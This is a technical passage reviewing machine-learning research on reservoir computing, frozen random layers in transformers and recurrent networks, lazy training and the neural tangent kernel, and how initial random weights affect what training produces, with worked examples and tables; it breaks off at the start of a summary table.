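A frozen reservoir avoids the problem because its recurrent weights are not trained. Training can treat the reservoir's current state as an ordinary input and stop the gradient there. This only works if nothing trainable comes before the reservoir, since a trained input layer would need gradients passed back through the reservoir, and therefore through time.

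McKee (2024), in *Reservoir Computing for Fast, Simplified Reinforcement Learning on Memory Tasks*, used a reservoir as the memory of a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent's observations, last action and last reward went directly into the reservoir. McKee trained two small networks that took the reservoir's state as input, one to choose the next action and one to estimate future reward. Other agents used a trained LSTM, GRU (a similar gated network) or plain recurrent network as their memory.

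In one task, the agent saw a symbol at each step and had to report whether the symbol from two steps ago matched the one from four steps ago. The agents with reservoirs learned this in about 5,000 episodes, while the gated networks needed about 50,000. The plain recurrent network also learned quickly, so the gated networks seem to have been slow here because they had to learn to operate their gates. In a maze task, however, the plain network never learned to return to a reward it had already found. A reservoir with mostly local connections learned this in about half as many episodes as the gated networks.

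McKee ran every agent eight times per task. In a task that required learning a sequence of actions, results varied much more between runs for gated networks than for reservoirs. McKee suggests that gated networks rely on chance because their initial weights must already produce some memory signal for training to strengthen. The experiments don't separate the effect of the reservoir's random weights from other randomness in the runs, and McKee tried only a few settings.

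The matching task also suits a reservoir because the agent only has to look back four steps. A frozen memory cannot adapt its time span to the task. In the one-neuron reservoir with a weight of 0.8, almost nothing remains of an input after 50 steps. Training could raise the weight to 0.99, which would leave 61%. A gated network can also learn to hold one important symbol and ignore everything that follows, whereas a reservoir keeps mixing new inputs into its state, relevant or not.

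### Reservoirs as language models

In *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) trained the output layers of echo state networks to predict the next token in about 100 million words of text. They compared these networks with an LSTM and with GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, both trained from scratch on a single pass through the same text. The table gives means and standard errors over four runs. BLiMP is the grammar test that Fehlauer and colleagues used, and guessing scores 50% on it.

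| Model | Loss on new text | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Echo state network, 1,024 neurons | 5.024 ± 0.003 | 56.2 ± 0.3 |
| Echo state network, 65,536 neurons | 4.690 ± 0.023 | 60.5 ± 0.2 |
| GPT-2 | 4.803 ± 0.011 | 58.7 ± 0.7 |
| LSTM | 4.120 ± 0.001 | 67.8 ± 0.2 |

The largest reservoir beat GPT-2, but mainly because GPT-2 had learned so little from one pass through this text. The version that OpenAI pretrained scores 82.2% on BLiMP. The LSTM is a fairer comparison because it is also recurrent, and it did much better than any of the reservoirs. Its lead of 7.3 points was far larger than the differences between runs of the largest reservoir, whose BLiMP scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points (twice the standard error, since there were four runs).

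A more flexible readout can make up for some of a reservoir's disadvantage against a fully trained network. In *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*, Köster and Uchida (2025) trained models to predict the next character in Shakespeare, giving each type of model about the same number of trainable weights. With about 155,000 trainable weights, a transformer reached a test loss of 1.67, and a reservoir of 2,600 neurons with an ordinary linear readout reached 2.01. When they replaced the linear readout with a small trained network that recalculates the readout weights for every state, a reservoir of 160 neurons reached 1.73. This closed about 80% of the gap to the transformer without training the reservoir. They report a single loss for each model, so the effect of the reservoir's random initialisation remains unknown.

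### Random layers between trained ones

In a transformer layer, attention lets each position in a text collect information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In *Reservoir Transformers*, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) froze some of these layers at their random starting weights and placed them between trained layers. The table shows their BLEU scores for German–English translation, with standard deviations over three seeds. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

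| Trained layers in the encoder | No random layers | Two random layers added |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34.52 ± 0.07 | 34.80 ± 0.07 |
| 8 | 34.59 ± 0.11 | 34.70 ± 0.03 |
| 10 | 34.56 ± 0.05 | 34.78 ± 0.04 |

Adding random layers slightly improved the translations, even though the number of trainable weights stayed the same. Results on a larger English–German dataset were more mixed. With four frozen layers, the score ranged from 0.20 points below to 0.42 above that of a fully trained network with the same total number of layers. Random feed-forward layers without attention were more reliable on this dataset, so Shen and colleagues conclude that any attention in a layer needs training.

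A random layer does little damage because each part of a transformer layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Later layers therefore still receive the original information and can learn which of the random additions are useful. Earlier layers can adapt too, because the gradient still passes back through the frozen layer. A rough gradient seems to be enough. When Shen and colleagues replaced the gradient through the frozen layers with a learned estimate, an eight-layer encoder with two frozen layers scored 34.75, and each pass through the data took 16% less time than with full training.

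These experiments show that a transformer can still work when a few of its layers are left untrained, but they provide little evidence about what random layers can do alone, since most of the network was trained.

### Finding an algorithm in a random transformer

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) went much further and froze every layer between the input and the output. They trained only the output layer and the embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token and its position. One task was addition modulo 199, in which the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 199.

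A clock shows how a network can do this. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because the angles 270° and 150° add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°. For a modulus of $p$, place each number $a$ at the angle $\omega a$ on a circle, with $\omega = 2\pi/p$. The network then needs the position of the sum, which it can get from

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

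and a similar formula for the sine. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer can compute $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the correct one.

The embeddings can learn the circle, and the output layer can learn the final comparison. The products in the middle have to come from the frozen layers. Nobody designed these layers to multiply, but they apply many different random nonlinear functions, and training can choose what to feed them. Suppose a frozen network receives three numbers and computes

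$$h_1h_2 + h_3^2.$$

This becomes multiplication whenever $h_3=0$, though it isn't multiplication in general. An embedding can therefore turn the network into a multiplier, without changing the network itself, by putting the two numbers to be multiplied in $h_1$ and $h_2$ and leaving $h_3$ at zero. In a real transformer with 1,024 numbers per position, training can place the circle in a vast range of directions. Zhong and Andreas call this choice of directions subspace selection.

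Their measurements support this explanation. The trained embeddings formed circles, and ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings and 64% of the variation after the first frozen layer. If the variation were spread evenly over 1,024 directions, ten would account for only 1%. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%, so the computation was not confined to a few neurons.

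The table shows how much depends on training the input as well as the output. All figures are medians over ten random restarts.

| Trained parts | Pairs seen in training | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 47.9% | 0.4% |
| Embeddings only | 68.3% | 1.2% |
| Token embeddings and output layer | 100% | 100% |

When only the output layer is trained, as in ordinary reservoir computing, the network memorises about half of the training pairs and does no better than guessing on new ones. The same kind of random network learns to add if the input vectors are also trained.

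With 1,024 numbers per position, random transformers consistently reached 100% across restarts on this and three other tasks, so the random draw didn't affect the result, although the embeddings presumably have to suit the particular frozen weights. With only 16 numbers per position, a random transformer got 1.3% of the sums right, while a fully trained one got 97.2%. A small random network offers too few directions to choose from, whereas full training can build the circuit the task needs.

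*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for transformers in which every weight is random. With probability 1 over the draw of weights, some prompt, consisting of a list of freely chosen vectors, makes the network approximate kernel regression, a standard smoothing method. Probability 1 is a stronger guarantee than the "positive probability" in the embedding theorem for reservoirs, but the result includes a constant that depends on the drawn weights, so some draws may still be much worse than others.

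Random transformers are much weaker when a task needs many dimensions at once. When memorising arbitrary facts, the random network stored 0.41 bits per trainable weight and the fully trained one stored 2.88. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable weights had a loss of 2.64, roughly the same as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical, but its stories made little sense.

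### Random attention

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze individual parts of a transformer to find out what each contributes. Attention gives each position $i$ a score for every position $j$ it can collect information from. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors at the two positions, the score is essentially

$$(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j) = h_i^\top M h_j, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

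In one version, Dong and colleagues froze the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$, which are normally trained, at their random starting values. In another, called MixiT, they replaced the attention scores with fixed random numbers that depend only on the positions and not on the text. They trained the other parts of both versions.

| Test | Fully trained | Random queries and keys | MixiT |
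|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value in a list (accuracy) | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Wikipedia text (loss) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Positive or negative review (accuracy) | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

Random queries and keys work surprisingly well because freezing them fixes only $M$, and training can still change the vectors $h$. A position with the vector $u$ gives its highest scores to positions whose vectors point in the direction $M^\top u$. Trained embeddings and layers can therefore give the position that holds the needed information a vector in that direction. Dong and colleagues found that the model with random queries and keys also formed induction heads. MixiT can't do this because its scores don't depend on the text. It still judges reviews well, which suggests that this task depends mostly on which words occur and not on finding a particular one.

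Freezing the feed-forward networks instead had the opposite effect. The model could still find values in a list, but it memorised only 19% of a set of arbitrary facts, compared with 69% when the queries and keys were random. It had little more than half as many trainable weights as the model with random queries and keys, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, since it stored only half as much per trainable weight.

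Networks with random layers can become less accurate as they get deeper. Dong and colleagues repeated Zhong and Andreas's training method on the addition of ten-digit numbers, and accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight. The random layers made the vectors at different positions increasingly alike, so less information about the individual digits survived. MixiT uses random numbers with a scale and average chosen to prevent this, and it got 100% even with 16 layers, though its trained feed-forward networks must also have helped. The drop in accuracy comes from the distribution of the random weights, so drawing new weights from the same distribution would probably not fix it.

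Tasks vary in whether they need trained layers. *Frozen in Time* (2025) reports that a time-series forecasting transformer could match a fully trained one when all its encoder layers stayed random and only the final prediction layer was trained. By contrast, *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen random layers with six frozen layers from Gemma 4, a pretrained language model. On a copying task, two random draws scored 0.283 and 0.308, and the pretrained layers scored 0.181 (lower is better). On addition, the two draws scored 0.380 and 0.379, and the pretrained layers scored 0.209. The gap between random and pretrained layers was several times larger than the gap between the draws, though two draws are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

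### How much does the frozen draw matter?

Once training adjusts anything before a frozen part, the fit is no longer a linear regression and can have many solutions. For example, a network might multiply its input $x$ by a trainable weight $e$ and pass the result to a frozen neuron that outputs its sine, so that the network computes $\sin(ex)$. If the only training example is that an input of 1 should give 0, the squared error is $\sin^2 e$, which is zero at every multiple of $\pi$. Gradient descent with small steps ends at $e=0$ when it starts from $e=0.5$, and at $e=\pi$ when it starts from $e=2$. Both networks fit the training example perfectly, but for an input of 0.5 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

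Wieting and Kiela avoided this problem by keeping their word vectors fixed while they trained the classifier. Training only the readout doesn't always avoid it, though. To save memory, Ueda and colleagues wrote their output matrix as the product of two smaller trained matrices, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product, as with the two weights $a$ and $b$ in Das and colleagues' example.

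Training noise and the starting values of the trained weights therefore matter again, and they can matter more than the frozen draw. *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) describes a reservoir attached to a pretrained language model. When only a readout was trained, the draw made a clear difference, with memory capacity ranging from 17.4 to 20.7 across 12 reservoirs. The next experiment also trained small parts of the language model, with four training runs for each of six reservoirs. Results varied so much between runs that the paper recommends choosing among runs instead of among reservoirs. The training was very short, so longer training might reveal a difference between the reservoirs.

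One reason the draw matters less in such networks is that the trained parts can adapt to it. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) studies gates that decide which positions attention may use. It attributes the difficulty of beating random gates when the other weights are trained too to the rest of the network learning to work with whatever gates it has. When the query, key and value weights were frozen so that they could not adapt, random gates gave a perplexity of 46.86 and trained gates 37.29. Even with those weights frozen, different random gates hardly changed the result, with a standard deviation of only 0.10 over three seeds.

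All these comparisons concern scores. Unless the networks get every answer right, those with different frozen draws could still disagree on individual inputs.

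## When can the result of full training be calculated from the initial weights?

When training changes every weight, a single regression no longer gives the trained network. In ordinary image networks trained this way, even a tiny error in the initial weights ruins a forecast of individual answers. But theorists can calculate the outcome of full training in advance for some networks. In some of these, the weights change so little that the network behaves much like a reservoir with a trained readout. In others, the weights change a lot, but their path depends on a few numbers that can be computed from the initial weights.

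### Lazy training

A smooth curve looks straight if one zooms in far enough. The same is true of a network's output $f(w,x)$ as a function of its weights $w$. Close to the starting weights $w_0$,

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The random draw fixes the slopes $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$. They can depend on the input $x$ in a complicated way, but the weights only multiply them. So this is a linear model on fixed random features, with the slopes as the features, just as the neurons' activities are the features in a reservoir.

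The approximation is always good at the start of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy if the approximation stays good until the end. The paper argues that laziness comes more from the scale of the network's output than from the number of weights.

A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose it computes $\alpha(w^2-1)$ and starts at $w=1$, where its output is zero, and the correct output is 1. If $\alpha=1$, the weight has to rise to 1.414, but the straight-line approximation gives 1.5, because the slope of the output with respect to $w$ increases by 41% on the way. If $\alpha=100$, the weight has to rise to 1.00499, the approximation gives 1.005, and the slope increases by 0.5%. With a larger multiplier, the weight doesn't have to move as far to reach the correct output, so the slope changes less.

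For the squared error, Chizat and colleagues measure this with

$$\kappa = \lVert h(w_0)-y^*\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2h(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Dh(w_0)\rVert^2}$$

where $h(w_0)$ stands for the initial outputs, $y^*$ for the correct ones, $Dh$ for the slopes and $D^2h$ for the curvature. Training is lazy if $\kappa$ is far below one. In the one-weight model it is $1/(2\alpha)$, which gives 0.5 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.005 for $\alpha=100$.

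Width can have the same effect. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons whose output is the sum of their contributions times a factor $\alpha(m)$. If the initial contributions average zero, $\kappa$ is on average at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{m\,\alpha(m)}.$$

With the common choice $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$, both terms equal $1/\sqrt m$, so wider networks are lazier because each of their many neurons needs to move only slightly. Larger initial weights also make training lazier, as long as the initial output stays small. This is consistent with the poor accuracy that Das and colleagues found at large initialisation scales.

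### The tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what a lazy network learns. The tangent kernel compares two inputs by multiplying their slopes and adding up over all the weights:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f(w,x)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial f(w,x')}{\partial w_i}.$$

The neural tangent kernel determines how much a training step on $x'$ changes the network's output for $x$. In general, the kernel depends on the random draw of initial weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, it depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the initialisation scale, and stays constant during training.

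With a constant kernel, one can solve the training equations. If training minimises the squared error and runs to the end, the finished network computes

$$f_\infty(x) = k_x^\top K^{-1}y + \Big(f_0(x) - k_x^\top K^{-1}y_0\Big)$$

where $K$ is now the table of kernel values between training inputs, $k_x$ lists the values between $x$ and each training input, $y$ holds the correct answers, and $y_0$ and $f_0(x)$ are the untrained network's outputs on the training inputs and on $x$. The part before the bracket is the same for every draw. The bracket contains the whole effect of the draw, and it is zero on the training inputs, where every finished network gives the correct answer.

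Suppose there is one training input, with the correct answer 1, and its kernel value is 1 with itself and 0.47 with a new input. One draw initially outputs 0.5 on the training input and 0.2 on the new one. After training, its answer to the new input is

$$0.47 + (0.2 - 0.47\times0.5) \approx 0.44.$$

Another draw starts with outputs of −0.3 and 0.4, and after training its answer on the new input is about 1.01. Both trained networks fit the training example perfectly but give different answers on the new input. Anyone who knows the two untrained networks can calculate this difference without training either of them.

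Chizat and colleagues describe how to remove this dependence on the draw, either by subtracting the untrained network's output from the network's output throughout training or by starting with pairs of neurons whose contributions cancel. Either method makes $f_0$ zero, so both draws in the example would give 0.47.

### How a lazy network differs from a reservoir

To see what a lazy network shares with a reservoir, take one hidden layer with input weights $a_j$ and output weights $b_j$:

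$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,\sigma(a_j\cdot x).$$

Its tangent kernel is

$$\frac1m\sum_j \sigma(a_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(a_j\cdot x') \;+\; \frac1m\sum_j b_j^2\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(a_j\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'.$$

The sum before the plus sign comes from training the output weights, and the sum after it comes from training the hidden weights. The first sum is the random-feature kernel, which is the whole kernel when only the output weights are trained.

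The difference can be substantial. Suppose $\sigma$ keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, all the weights are drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, and two inputs of length 1 are at an angle of 60°. In a wide network, the output weights contribute 0.304 to the kernel and the hidden weights 0.167, which gives the 0.47 used above. For two identical inputs, each contributes 0.5. If only the output weights were trained, starting from zero, the answer to the new input would therefore be $0.304/0.5$, or about 0.61. The lazy network gives 0.47 because it treats the two inputs as less alike.

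Unlike a reservoir, a lazy network also carries over its initial function $f_0$, and its features are only approximately fixed at any finite width.

The hidden weights still learn something in the lazy regime. Each neuron's activity hardly changes, but Jacot and colleagues point out that these tiny changes add up over a wide layer to a significant change in the output.

### Lazy networks at finite width

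In one test of the theory on real networks, Jacot and colleagues computed the kernels of ten random initialisations at a width of 500 and ten at 10,000. The kernels differed less at the larger width. After 200 training steps, the kernel had grown noticeably in the narrower networks but hardly at all in the wider ones.

In another test, they trained networks with 50 and 1,000 neurons per layer on four points on a circle, again with ten random initialisations each. Even with only 50 neurons, the mean and spread of the trained networks' functions were close to the theoretical values. This confirms the predicted distribution across initialisations, but it doesn't test the stronger claim that a particular network's outputs after training can be predicted from its $f_0$.

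The formula for $f_\infty$ also assumes that training runs to the end, which can take a very long time. The theory splits the error into components, and each one shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$ at its own rate $\lambda$. For 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest rates were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The fastest component shrinks by a factor of $e$ in about 22 units of time, and the next one takes over 900. The theory can still predict the network's function at any given time, but if training stops early, the network will not have reached $f_\infty$.

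Slow components may explain a disappointing result for image networks. Chizat and colleagues made two standard designs seven or eight times wider than usual and multiplied their output by ten million to force them into the lazy regime. They then trained these networks on CIFAR-10. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of equally wide networks trained normally.

| Network | Training images | Test images |
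|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4 | 91.0 |

The lazy networks did not even fit the training images, although a linear model with so many weights should be able to. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which makes some components learn extremely slowly. The lazy networks also did worse than an earlier method that reached 84.2% by training only a linear classifier on random features. A different lazy design, built to avoid the conditioning problem, reached 77.4% without data augmentation, so lazy networks can exceed 62%. But the ordinary networks are far more accurate than any of these, and they achieve this by leaving the regime in which the formula applies.

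### Features that change in a predictable way

The outcome can be predictable even when the features change completely. If the factor $\alpha(m)$ is $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, the output is an average over neurons, and the term $1/(m\alpha(m))$ in the bound on $\kappa$ equals one at every width. Width therefore no longer forces training to be lazy. As long as the learning rate grows in proportion to $m$, the speed at which each neuron moves does not shrink as the network gets wider.

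How a neuron's weights change during training depends on their current values and on the network's current errors. The other neurons affect it only through those errors, which depend on an average over all the neurons. With very many neurons, this average is practically the same for every random draw of the initial weights. Theorists can then use an equation for the distribution of the neurons' weights to calculate how the whole population changes. They call this the mean-field limit.

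For example, suppose each neuron takes two inputs and computes $(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)^2$, and the network averages over its neurons. If the initial weights come from a bell curve with variance 1, the untrained network computes roughly $x_1^2+x_2^2$. Now suppose the correct answer is $4x_1^2$ and the training inputs also come from a bell curve. In the limit, a neuron that starts with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ ends at $(2w_1,0)$, so it no longer responds to $x_2$. The features change a great deal, but we can still calculate each neuron's final weights from its initial ones.

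In a finite network, the factor differs slightly from 2. With 100 neurons, the mean square of the initial first weights typically differs from 1 by 14%, which shifts the factor by about 7%. With 10,000 neurons, the shift is about 0.7%. These fluctuations shrink as $1/\sqrt m$, as they do in a reservoir.

Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on a task where a network with three hidden neurons and 100 inputs generated the correct answers. The test error rose with $1/\sqrt m$ as the trained network became wider and lazier, but stayed close to zero with $1/m$. Greg Yang and Edward Hu later found the maximal-update parametrisation, a scaling for deep networks under which every layer keeps learning features as the width grows. Its infinite-width limit is also deterministic.

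It's less clear how well these limits describe networks of ordinary width. Networks close to a deterministic limit would give almost the same answers from any seed, but Jordan's image networks gave different answers on about 5% of images. That isn't a fair test of the theory, because ordinary training recipes don't follow the mean-field scaling. Kwok and colleagues' wider networks were more stable, as expected from these limits, but some sensitivity remained.

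### When luck at the start decides how long training takes

Averaging does not remove every effect of the random initial weights. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies a network in which small initial differences grow exponentially, but at a calculable rate.

The correct answers come from a "teacher" network with $N$ inputs and $p^*$ hidden neurons:

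$$y(x) = \frac{1}{p^*}\sum_{l=1}^{p^*}\left(\frac{w_l^*\cdot x}{\sqrt N}\right)^2.$$

The "student" has the same form, with $p$ neurons and weights $w_k$. It learns by stochastic gradient descent and sees each example only once. The important quantities are the overlaps between student and teacher neurons,

$$\rho_{kl} = \frac{w_k\cdot w_l^*}{N}.$$

Every neuron's weights initially have a squared length of $N$, so an overlap of 1 means two neurons are identical. Random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, with overlaps typically about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs.

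At first, only the lengths of the student's weight vectors change. Their squared length divided by $N$, called $Q$, quickly settles at $p/(p+2)$. While the overlaps are small, each of them grows at the relative rate

$$\frac4p\left[1+\frac{2}{p^*}-\frac{(p+2)\,Q}{p}\right].$$

Once $Q$ has settled, the last term equals 1, and the rate becomes $8/(pp^*)$. The loss barely falls during this plateau, because the student is still almost unrelated to the teacher. An overlap that starts at $\rho_0$ reaches a size of about 1 after roughly

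$$t \approx \frac{pp^*}{8}\,\ln\frac{1}{\rho_0}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of examples divided by $N$ and multiplied by the learning rate. All the overlaps grow independently and at the same rate, so the one that starts largest becomes large first and determines when the network leaves the plateau.

Bocchi and colleagues simulate a student with six neurons and a teacher with three, so $pp^*/8 = 2.25$. The escape takes about $2.25\times\ln 100 \approx 10.4$ units of time if the largest initial overlap is 0.01, and about 7.9 if it is 0.03. The simulations use 10,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, so these times correspond to about 10.4 million and 7.9 million examples. Both figures are rough, because the growth law no longer holds when the overlaps become large.

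A larger $N$ does not bring the escape times of different draws closer together. If $N$ is 100 times larger, every overlap starts about ten times smaller, which adds $2.25\times\ln 10\approx 5.2$ to every escape time, so the lucky draw still escapes 2.5 time units before the unlucky one. Training amplifies the initial differences between draws, so they still matter even though they would vanish from an average.

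Adding neurons to the student hardly speeds up training. The growth rate falls as $p$ increases, but the best learning rate rises in proportion to $p$, and the two effects cancel. The larger student's loss is still slightly lower at any given time. According to Bocchi and colleagues' formula for the average loss, with initial overlaps of about 0.01 and a teacher with three neurons, a student with 30 neurons halves its loss only about 5% sooner than a student with three.

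### Which solution the student reaches

The student can match the teacher exactly in infinitely many ways. Its output depends on its weight matrix $W$ only through $W^\top W$, and one can rotate the neurons into mixtures of each other without changing this product. For six student and three teacher neurons, the solutions form a continuous surface with

$$pp^*-\frac{p^*(p^*+1)}{2} = 18-6 = 12$$

dimensions.

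Bocchi and colleagues argue that training ends at the solution closest to the initial weights. If $\rho_0$ now stands for the whole table of initial overlaps, the final table is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{p^*}}\;\rho_0\left(\rho_0^\top\rho_0\right)^{-1/2}.$$

Suppose there are two student neurons and one teacher neuron, and the initial overlaps are 0.03 and 0.01. Both overlaps grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1, and they stop at about 1.34 and 0.45, where the student's error is zero. If the random initialisation had swapped the two overlaps, the final weights would be swapped too.

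In simulations, a student moved towards the solution predicted from its own initial weights, while students with other initial weights ended up elsewhere on the surface. The proof is incomplete, however. It assumes that the student's neurons start exactly perpendicular to one another, and one step relies on an assumption that only numerical results support.

For any given input, these solutions all give the same output. The initial weights therefore determine how long training takes and what the final weights are, but not how the trained network behaves. Two student networks would give different outputs only if training stopped while one was still on the plateau.

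The forecast also requires the teacher's weights to compute the overlaps. In a real task nobody has these weights, because they are what the student is meant to learn. The lazy formula is more practical in this respect, since it requires only the training data and the untrained network.

### A small change fitted to a random matrix

Recurrent networks offer a closer comparison with reservoirs, because full training can start from the same kind of random matrix that a reservoir leaves alone. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained networks of 256 neurons on three tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering the sign of the last pulse in each of two channels. Training was free to change every connection. They then split the finished connections into the initial random matrix and the change:

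$$W = W_0 + \Delta W.$$

The entries of $W_0$ have variance $g^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $g$ sets the initialisation scale.

The change $\Delta W$ was much smaller than $W_0$ and close to a matrix of low rank. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row, so 512 numbers are enough to describe all 65,536 entries. A matrix of rank $R$ is a sum of $R$ such matrices. Schuessler and colleagues replaced $\Delta W$ with its best low-rank approximation and found that a rank between 2 and 10 was enough to solve the tasks. In a larger network that classified film reviews, a change of rank 10 gave the full accuracy. One could therefore store such a network as a random seed and the low-rank change.

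Although the change is small, training fits $\Delta W$ to the particular random draw of $W_0$. Schuessler and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of $W_0$ in a trained network and leaving $\Delta W$ as it was. Shuffling preserves the scale and distribution of the weights but amounts to a different random draw. In all three tasks, the loss rose sharply unless $W_0$ was very weak. A network trained from the shuffled matrix could presumably learn the task just as well, but with a different $\Delta W$.

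### Calculating the benefit of the random matrix

To explain this, Schuessler and colleagues analysed a linear network with a much simpler task. It receives a constant input of 1 through a vector $m$, reads out its state through a vector $v$, and has to produce a target output $\hat z$. After a long time, its output is

$$z = v^\top(I-W)^{-1}m.$$

The signal goes round the recurrent connections again and again, so that with the initial weights

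$$(I-W_0)^{-1}m = m + W_0m + W_0^2m + \dots$$

Each pass through a large random matrix multiplies the squared length of the vector by about $g^2$ and turns it in an unrelated direction. The squared lengths therefore add up to

$$1+g^2+g^4+\dots = \frac{1}{1-g^2} = \beta.$$

This number depends on the scale of the weights but not on the draw, apart from deviations of order $1/\sqrt N$. The random connections make the gradient larger by a factor of $\beta$, and they also reduce the size of the change that the network needs by the same factor. To a first approximation, the output after a training time $\tau$ is $\hat z\beta^2\tau$, so learning takes

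$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{\beta^2} = (1-g^2)^2.$$

If $g=0.6$, then $\beta\approx1.56$ and $\tau^*\approx0.41$, so the network learns in about 41% of the time it would need if it started with no recurrent connections. In simulations, the benefit of a larger $g$ closely matched this formula, although the learning times themselves often differed from the first-order values.

The same approximation predicts the result of the shuffling test. A shuffled $W_0$ no longer amplifies $\Delta W$, so the output falls from $\hat z$ to $\hat z/\beta^2$, and the loss returns to a share $(1-1/\beta^2)^2$ of its initial value:

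| Initialisation scale $g$ | Learning time $\tau^*$ | Loss after shuffling, as a share of the initial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 93% |

This explains why shuffling does little harm when the random part is weak. The simulations matched the predicted pattern overall, but the size of the loss differed noticeably from the prediction, especially for a large target.

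The learning time can be predicted from the scale of the initial weights alone, but which connections training changes depends on the specific weights drawn. To first order, the weight change $\Delta W$ is proportional to $B^\top v\,m^\top B^\top$, where $B=(I-W_0)^{-1}$, so anyone who knows $W_0$, $m$ and $v$ can calculate it before training.

A small change in the weights doesn't guarantee that training is lazy in a recurrent network, because recurrent connections can turn it into a large and nonlinear change in behaviour. For example, a single linear neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.9 multiplies a constant input by $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Raising the weight to 0.95 doubles this to 20, but the straight-line approximation around 0.9 gives only 15.

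The corrections need not depend on the draw. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, designed low-rank connections for several tasks and added them to a random matrix without taking its individual entries into account. In a large network, the main pattern of activity can be predicted from the designed part and the scale of the random part, so a new draw of the random matrix should make little difference. The fragile fit in the shuffling test therefore results from how gradient descent solves the task, and is not a property of every combination of random and low-rank connections.

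Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also note that closed-loop operation has the same mathematical form, because feeding a reservoir's output back into it adds a low-rank matrix to its random connections. With three outputs, as for the Lorenz system, the added matrix has rank at most three.

### Ten numbers instead of thousands of weights

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, ask what one needs to know about the initial weights to calculate the whole course of training. They leave out the random matrix and study networks whose recurrent weight matrix has rank one. Four vectors describe such a network: $m$ for the input, $z$ for the output, and $u$ and $v$ for the recurrent connections. A network of 1,000 neurons therefore has 4,000 weights, and training changes all of them.

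If the neurons are linear, the network's behaviour depends on only four overlaps between these vectors. Predicting how the network will learn also requires two other overlaps and the lengths of the four vectors, which don't affect its current behaviour. Ger and Barak derive equations for these ten numbers that give an exact description of learning when the steps are very small. Two networks with the same ten numbers will follow the same learning curve, even if their individual weights are quite different.

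Why the lengths matter is easiest to see in a network with two weights that computes $zmx$. Let one network have $z=m=1$ and another $z=2$, $m=0.5$. Both output $x$. A small training step changes the product $zm$ in proportion to

$$z^2+m^2,$$

which is 2 for one network and 4.25 for the other. The second network learns more than twice as fast, although no test of its behaviour before training could have revealed this. Ger and Barak found a similar effect in full-sized networks, where one of two networks with identical behaviour got stuck on a plateau for a while and the other didn't.

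The lengths can also show how the network was trained. In the linear case, gradient descent with very small steps conserves a matrix that generalises the quantity $a^2-b^2$ in Das and colleagues' example. When Ger and Barak trained a network on one task, then on another, and then on the original task again, all ten numbers returned to their earlier values. Adding noise to the correct answers broke the conservation law, and the lengths drifted while the network's behaviour stayed almost the same.

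For nonlinear neurons, the equations are exact only if the network is infinitely large and its weights stay normally distributed during training. In a simple memory task, a large network trained with a small learning rate came close to meeting these conditions, and its loss followed the predicted curve. With a higher learning rate or with Adam, the weights moved away from a normal distribution and the prediction became less accurate.

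### What the calculations assume

The table lists the conditions under which each calculation holds.

| Source | What one can calculate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
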